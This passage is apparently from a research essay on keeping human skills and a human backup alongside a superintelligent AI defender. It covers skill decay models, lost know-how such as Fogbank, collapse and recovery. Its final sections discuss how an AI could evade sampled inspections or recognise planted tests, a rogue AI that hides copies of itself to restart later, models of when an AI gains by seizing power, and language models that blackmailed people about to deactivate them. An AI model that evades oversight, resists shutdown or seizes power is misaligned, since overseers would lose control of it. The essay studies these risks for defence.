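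Manual control can also decline without practice. Among 126 randomly chosen airline pilots, recent practice was a better predictor of how well they flew a landing approach by hand than total experience. If the same holds for other work, a grid engineer who has not diagnosed a fault for ten years may remember how to throw the switches but be slow to work out which ones to throw.

### Why a better defender could leave a weaker backup

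People could prevent much of this by practising, but a reliable defender would make practice look like a waste of money. Gan and Gan modelled this incentive mathematically. In their model, an organisation uses human staff and an automated checker to catch errors, and the checker sometimes stops working. The organisation can pay to keep its staff in practice. It foresees that unused skill will fade and bears the full cost of every error it misses, so it has no reason to be careless.

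Evidence from different sources adds up in the model. Anyone can contribute 0.25 units, trained skill adds more, and so does the checker. If the organisation accepts false alarms on 5 per cent of sound work, the share of errors it catches is

Φ(√(total evidence) − 1.645),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. Gan and Gan calculated how much skill it would pay to keep with checkers of different quality:

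| | Weaker checker | Stronger checker |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence from the checker | 2.25 | 16 |
| Human skill the organisation keeps | 5.12 | 0.48 |
| Errors caught while the checker works | 86.8% | 99.3% |
| Errors caught when it first fails | 75.0% | 21.5% |
| Errors caught five periods later | 77.1% | 62.6% |
| Errors caught ten periods later | 77.8% | 71.5% |

The formula shows why the organisation with the stronger checker lets its staff's skill fade. While the checker worked, keeping 5.12 units of skill instead of 0.48 would raise the share of errors caught from about 99.3 per cent to 99.9, and few managers would pay much for that. But if the checker failed, the same extra skill would raise the share from 21.5 per cent to 75.

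These results are simulated, and their sizes depend on the numbers Gan and Gan chose. Their checker is unavailable a fifth of the time. A defender would presumably fail far less often, which would give people even less reason to practise. But the effect can disappear if a better checker makes human skill more useful, for example by raising warnings that only an expert can interpret.

The organisation recovers fairly quickly because it starts retraining at once. After ten periods, the difference between the two is only six percentage points. But this recovery would help little if a pathogen escaped in the first period.

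People could also compensate by being more cautious during an outage. If the organisation with the stronger checker accepts false alarms on 20 per cent of sound work instead of 5 per cent, it catches 50.6 per cent of errors from the start, without any extra skill. A sequencing laboratory could likewise investigate weaker signs of an outbreak if it had enough staff to follow up four times as many false alarms.

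Gan and Gan suggest that an organisation could set a minimum level of skill instead of waiting for practice to pay for itself. In their illustration, requiring staff to always be able to catch at least half of all errors unaided raises costs by about 15 per cent for an organisation with the strongest checker.

### Training that arrives too late

Retraining takes time, so people need more skill at the start of an outage than they need during it. Suppose that a task requires 1 unit of ability, that people lose 10 per cent of their ability each period, and that new training first helps after four periods. The existing staff must cover the first four periods themselves. If they start with exactly 1, they have 0.9, then 0.81, then 0.729, and they fall short from the second period onwards. To have 1 left in the fourth, they must start with

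1 ÷ 0.9³ = 1.372.

If a share *q* of ability survives each period and new trainees take *L* periods to become useful, the starting stock of ability must be 1/*q*^(*L* − 1) times the amount required. The extra stock needed grows quickly with training time. Suppose a country needs 1,000 infectious-disease specialists throughout an outage and a new one takes ten years to train. If it loses 5 per cent of its specialists' ability each year through forgetting and retirement, it should start with about 1,590 specialists. If it loses 10 per cent, it should start with about 2,580.

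The country needs fewer specialists in reserve if students are already partway through training when the defender fails. Treating real patients during the outage would also keep specialists in practice. Gan and Gan note that the reserve can be smaller if manual work maintains skill.

Regulators already require practice in some dangerous jobs. To keep an active licence, an American reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every three months. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. All operators also take a yearly test. An airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the 90 days before a flight.

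Such rules work only if somebody checks that people follow them. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, but three years later government auditors found that the agency lacked a good way to tell how often pilots did so. A society with a superintelligent defender would have to keep checking for much longer, without accidents to remind people why the checks mattered.

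People who defend against rare threats get few real cases to practise on. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends giving people some tasks that an AI could do more efficiently, and having the AI withdraw its help as trainees improve. It warns that people who see only the exceptional cases lack the everyday experience needed to handle them. For a sequencing laboratory, that would mean analysing ordinary samples by hand as well as holding an annual pandemic drill.

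The laboratory could also plant the genetic sequence of an imaginary virus in its data to see whether anyone noticed. Gan and Gan propose this kind of test, but calculate that even 100 planted errors and 100 clean cases would be too few to detect one period's loss of skill in their example. Managers who compared only one year's results with the next could easily miss a slow decline.

### Could a society lose an ability for good?

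Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, think that people could become so dependent on AI that they would find it almost impossible to recover their skills. They describe human ability with one equation:

d*H*/d*t* = α(*H* + ε)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − β*HD*.

*H* is human ability, from 0 for none to 1 for full competence, and *D* is the share of work that people hand to AI. The first part of the equation is learning, which comes only from the work people still do, 1 − *D*. People learn slowly when they know almost nothing, because new skills build on old ones, and slowly again when they have little left to learn. The small number ε, normally 0.01, allows for some learning from scratch. The second part is forgetting, which speeds up as people delegate more. The parameters α and β set the speeds of learning and forgetting.

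If we ignore ε and assume that learning and forgetting are equally fast, people's ability settles at 0.75 when they delegate a fifth of their work and at 0.33 when they delegate two fifths. It falls to zero when they delegate half or more. A modest increase in delegation can therefore cause a large loss of ability.

In a second equation, people delegate more work to the AI when it is better than they are and when others are delegating too. As people's ability falls, the AI's advantage grows, so they delegate even more.

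Park and colleagues simulated 100 people who follow these rules and varied the AI's capability, where 1 is as good as a human expert. Human ability stayed above 0.8 when the AI's capability was below 0.8, but was 0.59 at an AI capability of 0.85 and 0.16 at 0.9. The researchers estimated that the threshold for human ability to collapse is an AI capability of about 0.85, and between 0.82 and 0.92 under other assumptions.

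According to the equations, once an AI is better than a fully skilled person, everyone eventually becomes completely dependent on it unless something forces them to practise. The exact threshold hardly matters here, because a superintelligent defender would be far better than human experts.

Forced practice helps less than Park and colleagues' summary suggests. They report that making people do 20 per cent of tasks without AI preserves 92 per cent more ability. With an AI at 0.9, ability rises from 0.159 to 0.305, still less than a third of full competence. People must do 40 per cent of tasks without AI to get slightly above half. Random AI failures also help, because they make people do the work themselves. If the AI is unavailable a quarter of the time, ability rises from 0.127 to 0.346, but a very reliable defender would rarely provide such practice.

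Park and colleagues also claim that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover, but their own equation doesn't support so long a recovery. In their supplement, they say that people starting from zero would need about 2,000 units of time to reach half of full ability, while in the main text they give a recovery time of about 78. Solving the equation without the AI, using their standard values (α = 0.05 and ε = 0.01), gives about 92. They seem to have reached the larger figure by assuming that learning stays as slow as it is at the start, although in the equation it speeds up as people learn more.

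Recovery over 92 units takes less than eight years if one unit is a month, about half of the fifteen-year outage in the asteroid example, and 92 years if one unit is a year. Raising ε from 0.01 to 0.1 roughly halves the time, to 45 units. Park and colleagues interpret ε as what survives in training programmes, documents and apprenticeships, so preserving these could be valuable even if few people keep the full skill.

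The trap is also strongest while the AI still works, because people keep choosing to use it. If the AI failed without turning hostile, everyone would lose that choice and have to practise again, though they would be learning during the emergency.

*Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) describes another model in which people can gradually cross a threshold and stay at a low level of ability after they stop relying on AI. The similar results are a reason to look for such thresholds, but neither model shows that they exist in real societies. Park and colleagues say the evidence supports their model's rates of forgetting, but its threshold remains a hypothesis.

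### How good are the estimated rates?

Even the rates of forgetting are doubtful. Park and colleagues took the loss reported in four areas and calculated a steady rate of decline from each. If people lose a share *d* of their ability in time *t*, the rate is −ln(1 − *d*)/*t*, and the time to lose half is ln(2) divided by that rate:

| Skill | Loss they assume | Period | Time to lose half |
|---|---|---|---|
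| Students' unaided exam performance | 17% | 4 sessions | 15 sessions |
| Doctors' detection of adenomas | 21% | 12 weeks | 8 months |
| GPS users' spatial memory | 30% | 3 years | 6 years |
| Pilots' awareness of their situation | 38% | 20 years | 29 years |

The students who practised with GPT-4 scored 17 per cent lower than other students on an exam without it. That figure probably doesn't measure forgetting, because they may have learned less in the first place, as Trifonov and Levit's distinction suggests. The colonoscopy figure comes from the Polish study, but the Norwegian doctors showed no clear loss. For spatial memory, Park and colleagues started from a correlation of −0.68 between GPS use and memory, which measures how closely the two vary together, not how much anyone's memory declined.

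The figure for pilots is the most misleading. Park and colleagues report that 38 per cent of pilots failed basic awareness tasks in a simulator, and they treat this as a 38 per cent loss of ability. But a small loss of ability can make many people fail a test. If the pass mark is 70 and pilots originally average 85, with most scoring within five points of that, almost all of them pass. If the average then falls to 71.5 and the spread stays the same, about 38 per cent fail, although the average score has fallen by only 16 per cent. With a different pass mark, the same loss could produce almost any failure rate.

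Their measure of AI capability has a similar weakness. They divide an AI's scores by those of human experts on four tests, covering general knowledge, short programming problems, medicine and law. The ratio is 0.86 for GPT-4 and 0.96 for GPT-4.1, released in April 2025. By that measure, AI had reached the danger zone by March 2023. But passing a medical exam is only a small part of being a doctor, and hospitals also consider cost, trust and legal responsibility before they hand over work. Park and colleagues accept that the scores may overstate what AI can do in practice.

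They also fitted their equation to school mathematics scores from 15 countries, using internet access as a stand-in for delegation. It matched the scores well with few adjustable numbers. They don't claim that the internet caused the decline in scores, and curricula and populations also changed over the same two decades. A government can't tell from any of this evidence whether its grid engineers would lose half their skill in five years or thirty.

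### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Historical cases give a better idea of how long people take to recover a lost skill. In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that nuclear weapons design depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and cannot fully put into words. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, and British scientists had worked on the wartime project, but both countries still took longer to build their first bombs than the Americans had. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if designers retired without successors, the world could partly "uninvent" the weapons, and later scientists would have to reinvent much of the craft.

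The United States lost the ability to make Fogbank, a secret material in some of its nuclear warheads. A plant in Tennessee made it until 1989. When the government decided around 2000 to refurbish the warheads, the plant had few records of the process and almost all of the experienced staff had left. Engineers needed years and tens of millions of dollars to make Fogbank again. Even after they rebuilt the process, the material came out wrong. They eventually discovered that it needed an impurity found in the original ingredients, which modern cleaning methods removed. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so they could not have written that down.

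The engineers who relearned how to make Fogbank worked under good conditions, with old samples, plenty of money and a working economy around them. The skill had also taken only about a decade to disappear. If a defender ran vaccine factories for fifty years, people could be left with far more gaps in their knowledge, and nobody would find them until the first batch failed.

Keeping even a few experts can make recovery much faster, because they can teach. Suppose a country needs 1,000 people with a certain skill, and each expert can train three others in a four-year course. If 250 experts remain, the country has 1,000 after one course. If only 50 remain, it needs three courses, or twelve years, even if graduates start teaching right away. If none remain, people have to start from manuals and experiments, as the Fogbank engineers did.

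People who have kept their skills and equipment can restore service within hours. In December 2015 hackers took control of the computers of three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. Engineers drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand within about six hours. The hackers had damaged the remote controls, so the companies ran parts of the network manually for months.

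The Ukrainian engineers could do this because the substations still had manual switches and the staff knew how to use them. A more automated network might have been harder to attack, but its owners could have removed the switches or stopped teaching staff to use them. Both would look like sensible savings as long as a superintelligent defender worked. Paying crews to run each substation by hand for a few days a year would preserve the skill and reveal any switches that no longer worked.

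## If civilisation collapsed, how much would human skill add to survival and rebuilding?

The Ukrainian crews restored power within hours partly because the rest of the country still worked. They had fuel for their vans, shops to buy food from and colleagues to call. After a collapse, people would have none of that. They might still meet the weakest standard of success, recovery, but that can mean three outcomes that writers often fail to distinguish: some people survive, they keep or regain farming and government, or they regain industry.

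| Outcome | Skills people need | How many people |
|---|---|---|
| Some people survive | Finding food and clean water, keeping warm, helping at births | One group of 100 to 1,000, with a balance of the sexes |
| Farming and government | Saving seed, keeping soil fertile, storing food, working metal, settling disputes | Probably thousands, in villages that trade and share teachers |
| Industry | Chemistry, mining, machine-making, electrical work, teaching | Probably tens of thousands of specialists, and the farmers who feed them |

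These numbers are all rough judgements. The number of farmers needed depends on how much food each one produces. If one farm worker can support five other people, as in Britain after its agricultural revolution, 10,000 farm workers can feed 50,000 specialists. If four workers in five have to farm, as in many pre-industrial societies, feeding the same number of specialists takes 200,000.

### Would anyone survive?

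Luisa Rodriguez, in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*, asks whether the survivors of a catastrophe would die out within about a generation. By collapse she means that nearly all of the world's critical systems, such as industrial farming, water, power and government, fail for more than six months. She considers three cases:

| Share of people killed | Other damage | Survivors | Extinction, in her judgement |
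|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 4 billion | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | Wrecked infrastructure and a nuclear winter | 800 million | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | The same, perhaps with biological weapons | 800,000 | Fairly unlikely |

She guesses that extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000. She says she spent only a few hours on most parts of the question.

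Rodriguez's main argument is that survivors would be scattered. Suppose 800,000 people live in 800 groups of 1,000, and each group has a 99 per cent chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 10,000, each still with a 99 per cent chance of dying out, the chance that all die out is 45 per cent. Rodriguez thinks a 90 per cent chance of dying out is the most anyone should assume for a group that size, which lowers the chance of losing all 80 to about 1 in 5,000.

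These figures depend heavily on each group's survival being independent of the others', as she acknowledges. Extra groups, like extra copies of the defender, give no protection against a common cause of failure, such as mirror bacteria in the soil.

Survivors would also have what Rodriguez, following the writer Lewis Dartnell, calls a grace period, when they could live on leftover supplies while they learned to produce food. It would be short if many people survived. She estimates that existing goods would support billions of people for several months to a year. In a later interview, Wiblin and Harris's *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (2021), she estimated that grain stocks would last only a week or two if everyone shared them. She expects violent competition until the population was small enough for supplies to last. After a catastrophe that killed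 99.99 per cent of people, food would spoil before the survivors could eat it all.

Many people already have the skills they would need. Rodriguez estimates that at least a tenth of the world's one to two billion subsistence farmers could keep farming after a collapse. People without such skills may fare worse. More than a hundred men of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic, where the Inuit had hunted for millennia. In Australia, the explorers Burke and Wills died among people who knew how to prepare nardoo, a desert plant that slowly depletes the body's vitamin B1 if prepared wrongly.

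Rodriguez replies that modern survivors would have books. She searched a popular survival handbook for the knowledge that would have saved the explorers and found nearly all of it, or close substitutes. But finding a technique in a book is much easier than performing it while hungry. She suggests a cheap test: having unprepared people try to survive with a survival guide and basic camping equipment.

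### Would they keep farming and government?

Farming greatly increases the number of people the Earth can support. Rodriguez cites estimates that it could support about 10 million hunter-gatherers with very primitive tools, but possibly as many as three billion skilled subsistence farmers. Early farmers in the Near East took around 2,000 years to go from first attempts to established agriculture. Survivors who still had seeds and knew how to sow them could skip most of that time.

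The value of skill in government is harder to estimate. After the atomic bomb destroyed or damaged about 90 per cent of Hiroshima's buildings, trains were running again within days and a bank reopened, although the bomb had apparently killed all the bank's staff. People who knew how to run a city evidently mattered, but the rest of the country could send them help, and nobody could do that in a global collapse.

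Some countries might avoid the worst effects of a collapse. According to Anglia Ruskin University (2021), Nick King and Aled Jones judged New Zealand the most resilient to a breakdown of global supply chains and finance. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord uses New Zealand to argue that a nuclear winter would probably not cause an unrecoverable collapse. His reasons, quoted in *Why I'm less optimistic than Toby Ord about New Zealand*, are that nobody is likely to target the country and that the sea would protect it from the worst of the cold.

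Boyd and Wilson, in *Islands, nuclear winter, and trade disruption as a human existential risk factor*, find that some islands could probably feed themselves in a nuclear winter. But they warn against assuming that New Zealand and Australia would keep their institutions and technology, because losing trade could deindustrialise them. An earlier study of New Zealand, which the Toda Peace Institute summarises, also called the country's recovery uncertain, even though a nuclear war would do it little direct damage. A good refuge therefore needs farmland and people who can make spare parts, fuel and medicines locally. It could prepare for this, and might then be able to help other regions.

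### Would they regain industry?

In *What We Owe the Future*, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that humanity would probably reindustrialise even if 99 per cent of people died. That would leave 80 million people, about as many as lived in 2500 BCE, but they would have modern machines to study and libraries to read, and some would probably be engineers or chemists.

Whether a rare skill survived would depend on how many people had it. Suppose 50,000 people can do something essential and a catastrophe kills 99.99 per cent of humanity at random. On average five of them survive, and the chance that none do is e^(−5), or less than 1 per cent. If only 5,000 people have the skill, the chance of losing all of them is 61 per cent. Rodriguez tried counting chemists with doctorates and found that plenty would remain after 99 per cent of people had died. She told Wiblin and Harris that essential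 jobs would probably start to disappear at around 99.99 per cent. She also pointed out that no single person knows how to run a power grid, so survivors with the right skills would have to be in the same place.

The most detailed estimate of how long rebuilding would take is a draft that Rodriguez wrote in 2019 and 2020 and later published with a warning that parts of it were probably wrong. It took people roughly 10,000 years to get from farming to industry, and she uses that as her starting point. She then guesses how much faster or slower survivors would be:

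| What would be different | Effect on speed |
|---|---|
| Leftover goods, but fewer natural resources | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Surviving knowledge, mainly in books | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Better health and faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Distrust of technology | 0.9 to 1 times |

Multiplying these implies that rebuilding would be 3 to 90 times as fast as the original process and take 100 to 3,700 years. If humanity was lucky to industrialise as early as it did, she estimates 1,000 to 33,000 years.

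Nearly all of the speed comes from institutions and values, a factor she calls very speculative. Without that factor, survivors could progress between half and nine times as fast as their ancestors, and rebuilding could take 18,000 years.

Survivors would have to avoid extinction until they had rebuilt. The formula for the race between a repair and a rival applies here too. If rebuilding takes 33,000 years on average and the natural extinction rate is 1 in 870,000 a year, the chance that rebuilding comes first is about 96 per cent. At 1 in 14,000 a year, it is about 30 per cent. Both extinction rates are upper bounds, so the real odds could be better, at least for people who know how to live without industry.

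Fuel could be a greater obstacle. *Irrecoverable collapse* argues that industrial civilisation couldn't restart along its original path, because people have used up the easily reached fossil fuels. MacAskill shares this worry about coal. Rodriguez answers that one surface mine in the United States produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice Britain's output in 1850, and that survivors could also make charcoal. She may be right about a collapse now, but not about one after another century of mining.

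She has become somewhat less optimistic since writing the draft, mainly because extreme global warming could make farming much harder for many thousands of years.

### Why small groups lose skills

In 2004 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich used Tasmania to explain how an isolated population can lose complex skills. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia about 10,000 years ago. Its few thousand people later stopped making bone tools and catching fish, and by the time Europeans arrived they used much simpler tools than mainlanders did.

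In Henrich's model, everyone in a generation tries to copy its most skilled member. Most learners fall short by an amount α, but they vary by an amount β, and occasionally one surpasses the teacher. The more learners there are, the better the best of them is likely to be. With *N* learners, the average skill changes in each generation by

−α + β(0.577 + ln *N*),

so a group keeps the skill only if *N* is at least e^(α/β − 0.577). If α is four times β, as it might be for a fairly easy skill, 31 learners are enough. If it is seven times β, the group needs about 620, and if it is ten times β, about 12,400. Groups that visit and teach one another count as one.

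Critics doubt that this is what happened. Dwight Read argued in 2006 that hunter-gatherers' tools depend more on environment than on population size. Tasmanians who could live on seals, shellfish and wallabies may have stopped making tools they didn't need. Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued in 2016 that the evidence doesn't show that population size drives such changes in general. Rodriguez mentions that one group of Tasmanians "apparently" forgot how to make fire, but Beth Gott has challenged that story, which rests largely on colonial observers not having seen Tasmanians make fire.

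Both explanations suggest that survivors of a collapse would lose complex skills but probably keep the ones that feed them. A village of 200 has too few learners to preserve industrial chemistry and no immediate use for it. The Tasmanians lived on their island for thousands of years with simpler tools, so losing complex skills threatens the return of industry far more than it threatens survival.

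### What practised skill adds to books and machines

Books would slow this loss. Rodriguez counts 2.6 million libraries worldwide, about 80,000 of them in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war. She thinks people could learn the most useful things from books, such as crop rotation and the fact that germs cause disease, but that much of medicine and science depends on tacit knowledge.

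Surviving objects can help too. Craftsmen needed two or three centuries to develop a precise metal screw, but anyone who salvages a good one can use it to cut more. Still, people can't always work out how to make something from a surviving example. For many centuries, Europeans had largely forgotten how to make concrete, even though the Pantheon still stood in Rome.

Practised skill makes the most difference when people have to get something right quickly. Suppose two villages have the same land, seeds, tools and farming manual, but one has experienced farmers and the other has beginners. Both need a year's food to last until the first harvest. The experienced farmers then grow all the food they need, while the beginners grow 40 per cent of it in the first harvest, 70 per cent in the second and all of it in the third. The beginners therefore need another 0.6 and then 0.3 years' supply from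 storage. If both villages start with eighteen months' food, only the experienced one avoids hunger, even though the beginners would farm just as well by the third harvest.

In this example, experience is worth about eleven months of stored food. A village with enough stored food could survive without experience, but even experienced people would starve if they had no stored food. In industry, an expert mainly saves time, since a chemist who has made sulphuric acid can warn others about mistakes that might otherwise delay them by years or kill them.

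### Would people raised under a defender do as well?

Rodriguez's optimism about survival depends heavily on today's subsistence farmers. Suppose there are 1.5 billion, a catastrophe kills 99 per cent of everyone, and a tenth of the remaining farmers still have usable land and seed. That leaves 1.5 million people who can farm immediately. If a defender had abolished scarcity and only 800,000 people still grew their own food, as a hobby, the same assumptions would leave 800. They could teach others, but most survivors would be too far away to learn from them before the food ran out.

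Other parts of the estimate might change too. Libraries might have closed because the defender answered every question. Machines that only robots can repair might have replaced the cars and pumps that survivors could strip for parts today. Leftover institutions, the largest item in Rodriguez's estimate of rebuilding speed, might help little if people had never governed themselves without the defender's advice.

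Experiencing disasters may help a society recover from later ones. Philip Riris and colleagues (2024) compared population declines around the world over the past 30,000 years and found that societies recovered faster if they had suffered declines more often. Those societies were small and mostly ancient, so the result may not apply to modern ones. If it does, a century of perfect protection would leave people poorly prepared to recover from a collapse.

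A defender could also leave people better prepared for a collapse than they are now. It could store several years' worth of food, print manuals it had tested on beginners, and put seeds and simple tools in thousands of places. These supplies could make up for much of the missing experience, according to the calculation for the two villages. They would be far cheaper than keeping a billion people on small farms, and most subsistence farmers would surely prefer to be richer.

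### Recovery with an adversary still at work

All these estimates assume that the cause of the collapse stops or fades afterwards. After a hostile failure, a superintelligence might still be running. It could search for survivors or destroy every new power station, so different groups' chances of surviving and rebuilding would no longer be independent. It might also leave people alive but prevent them from ever regaining control, which Sienicki and Sienicki count as permanent disempowerment even if people live comfortably.

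Hreczuch suggests that such an AI would have a reason to spare humanity, because people can survive infrastructure failures that stop computers and can rebuild from very little. If the AI exterminated them, it would lose the only known quick way of being restarted after a disaster. This argument is weaker if the AI can protect its own spare factories and power supplies. Even if it can't, it needs only a population that can repair computers on request, and Hreczuch accepts that it might still exploit people.

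Recovery after a hostile failure is therefore realistic mainly if the adversary destroys itself, breaks down or leaves without guarding the Earth. Human skill would matter a great deal after any of these events, although it would not have helped cause them.

### Rebuilding the same danger

Survivors who regained industry would also regain the ability to destroy themselves. *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* defines recovery as a civilisation regaining enough technology to cause its own collapse. Survivors might also find the old weapons, or a stored copy of the AI that had attacked them.

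Suppose each industrial civilisation has an even chance of reaching lasting safety before it collapses, and a 90 per cent chance of recovering if it does collapse. With no limit on the number of recoveries, humanity eventually reaches safety with probability

0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.5 × 0.9) = 91 per cent.

If there is only enough accessible fuel and metal for one recovery, the figure is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 73 per cent, compared with 50 per cent without any recovery. Even one more attempt is therefore valuable, unless survivors are sure to repeat the mistake. Rodriguez thinks there are probably enough resources to rebuild once or a few times, but perhaps not many times.

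Haydn Belfield, who wrote a chapter on recovery for *How Worlds Collapse*, considers both extinction and unrecoverable collapse unlikely. He thinks the political and ethical systems that would dominate the recovered world matter more. People could rebuild industry and still end up under a permanent tyranny. A useful archive would therefore include instructions for making steel, constitutions, and an honest account of what went wrong.

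### How much is a slow recovery worth?

If the long future matters most, even a very slow recovery is nearly as good as a fast one. A delay of 3,700 years is less than 0.4 per cent of a million-year future. A collapse that people never recover from could prevent almost as many future lives as extinction, as *Irrecoverable collapse* points out, and may be more likely. Parfit's reason for preventing extinction therefore also applies to preventing such a collapse.

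But someone who cares most about the people alive at the time will see a recovery that takes forty generations as little consolation for billions of deaths.

The two views would lead a government to preserve different skills. Suppose it can pay for only one of two programmes. An archive and a college of rare trades would raise the chance of eventual recovery from 80 to 90 per cent but save nobody at the time. Food stores and farming lessons would save 100 million people but leave the chance of recovery unchanged. A government concerned mainly with the long-term future would choose the first, and one concerned mainly with living people would choose the second. In practice the choice would be less stark, because some of the 100 million would know a trade and could teach it.

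## What good or harm does a human backup do before anything fails?

The people in a human backup are at work before anything fails, and they may affect whether the defender fails at all. They might notice it going wrong, make it easier to switch off, or make a takeover look too risky to attempt. They also cost money, and some of them know how to make things that could kill millions. Sceptics value the whole backup by what it would do after the defender failed, but that suits only parts such as an archive of rare trades, which is worth little until civilisation has collapsed.

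### Noticing that the defender is going wrong

An AI system can get worse without any visible breakdown. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, gives the example of a financial firm whose AI model approves loans. As the firm takes on a new kind of customer, the model makes more and more mistakes, but it still answers every application on time, so the firm's monitoring shows a healthy service. Shelby recommends giving such a system test cases with known answers and deciding beforehand how many mistakes count as a failure.

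Overseers could test a defender the same way. Real threats may be too rare to show that a defender has begun to miss one in five. If overseers planted twenty convincing but harmless threats, such as the genetic sequences of invented viruses, a defender that missed one in five would have only about a 1 per cent chance of catching them all.

To write those tests, people must know what a dangerous sequence looks like without asking the defender. They should also judge real cases before they see its verdict. Gan and Gan cite research showing that people who use an imperfect aid tend to miss what it fails to flag, and that neither expertise nor training has prevented this.

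Planted tests can work however intelligent the defender is, because the testers only need to know the answers to their own questions. They can't cover jobs that no human could ever do, and they don't help much if the defender is hiding something and recognises the tests. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) used four games between AI systems to estimate how well weaker systems can supervise stronger ones through a chain in which each trusted model checks a stronger one. With a gap of 400 points on a chess-style rating scale, oversight succeeded 52 per cent of the time in debates but only 10 per cent in a game about backdoors hidden in code. Success fell further with stronger systems, and a defender would be much more than 400 points ahead of people.

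People also can't check everything. Carlsmith, in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, points out that inspecting a sample of an AI's actions may not be enough if the AI needs only a few to succeed. If people inspect one action in ten, a plot that takes thirty actions has a 4 per cent chance of avoiding inspection altogether, but a plot that takes three has a 73 per cent chance. The inspectors would also have to recognise that an action was harmful. Human judges could therefore catch many faults in a defender that had got worse, but probably not a plot by a defender that hid its intentions.

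### Being able to switch it off

Spotting a fault is of little use if nobody dares to act on it. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are more likely to order a harsh shutdown if they know society would survive it. They could then act on much weaker evidence, as in the earlier calculation.

A backup also affects how long the defender can stay off. Suppose engineers need six months to examine the defender thoroughly and are equally likely to find the fault at any point in that time. If society can manage without the defender for only one month, the engineers have a one in six chance of finding the fault before they have to switch it back on.

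Against an adversary, people might have to wait much longer. Gruetzemacher describes a rogue AI that hides pieces of itself on people's devices, along with a program that follows the news. When the news suggests that restrictions are ending, the program restarts the AI, which can then learn from its first defeat. Replacing computers and networks, or leaving them disconnected indefinitely, would almost certainly prevent this, but only a society that could live without them for a long time could choose either option.

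None of this works unless people control the switch and leaders have good reason to believe that farms, hospitals and waterworks would keep running. According to Gruetzemacher, no state has acted on the research into feeding people after a catastrophe.

The capability gap hardly matters if a faulty defender still obeys, but a large gap probably removes the benefit if the defender resists. Even if a superintelligence couldn't block the switch, it might persuade leaders that the evidence against it was wrong.

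### Making a takeover look risky

According to Carlsmith, an AI goes rogue when its best option for doing so looks better to it than its best option for cooperating. A human backup could make going rogue look worse by lowering its chance of success. The backup can deter only an adversary that knows about it and has something to lose.

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models the AI's choice mathematically. A cooperative AI earns a reward *r* in each period until people shut it down for good, which they do with probability *p* per period. The AI values a reward one period later at γ times the same reward now. Cooperation is then worth

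*r* ÷ (1 − γ(1 − *p*)).

Seizing power reduces the AI's reward by *C* but makes it safe from shutdown, so it is worth γ*r* ÷ (1 − γ) − *C*. If *r* is 1, γ is 0.99 and *p* is 0.01, cooperation is worth about 50 and seizing power is worth 99 − *C*. An AI that cared only about its own reward would therefore seize power unless *C* was more than about 49.

Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds, so a backup cannot deter the AI by making failure more likely. Suppose instead that a takeover succeeds with probability *s*, that a failed attempt ends in permanent shutdown, and that *C* is zero. The AI gains by attacking only if 99*s* is greater than about 50, which means its chance of success must be slightly better than even. A backup that cut that chance from 60 to 40 per cent would deter the AI, but a cut from 99.9 to 99 per cent would not. With a very large capability gap, the backup's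 effect would probably be closer to the smaller cut.

Being ready to shut the AI down can make it harder to deter the AI from attacking. If the chance of shutdown rises from 1 to 5 per cent per period, cooperation loses so much value that the AI should attack if its chance of winning is above about 17 per cent. People could avoid much of this problem by shutting the AI down only when they had evidence against it, and restarting it if they found nothing wrong, because this would reduce the risk to a cooperative AI.

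Some evidence suggests that AI systems respond to the risk of being caught. *Agentic Misalignment Deterrence* describes an experiment that put three language models in a scenario where, in earlier research, models had blackmailed the people about to deactivate them. Harmful behavior fell by 18 to 49 percentage points when the models' instructions stated a higher chance of an audit. Warning them that engineers would lose their jobs, or that people would deactivate other AI agents, made no consistent difference. But these were 2025 models, and their only information about the odds came from the experimenters. A superintelligence would estimate the odds itself and might see that a backup was weak.

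Successful deterrence can also make people less watchful. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue that stronger penalties can discourage an AI from misbehaving but also reduce the incentive to audit it. An auditor who must spend resources on each inspection and almost never finds anything has little reason to keep looking.

### What the money could have done instead

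Some of the people who would build a backup could otherwise be testing the defender. In the invented example from earlier, the chance per century is 1 per cent for a hostile failure and 4 per cent for a non-hostile one, and nine in ten hostile failures end in catastrophe. If moving staff to the backup raises the chance of a hostile failure to 1.1 per cent, it adds 0.09 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. To offset that, the backup must cut the chance that a non-hostile failure ends in catastrophe by 2.25 percentage points.

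Moving AI engineers and security experts to the human backup does the most harm, because work on the defender also requires them. Training farmers and grid crews takes money, but it diverts few people who could have made the defender safer.

The skill staff need also rises steeply with the standard people set. In Gan and Gan's illustration, staff who can catch half of all errors unaided would need about six times as much skill to catch 99 per cent.

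Some of the practice could also be pointless. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) accepts that making workers preserve manual routines can waste their time, and recommends letting AI take over any routine that doesn't exercise an ability that matters. Governments have little to guide that choice, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found little concrete evidence on whether measures to build resilience to AI work.

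### A backup that exists only on paper

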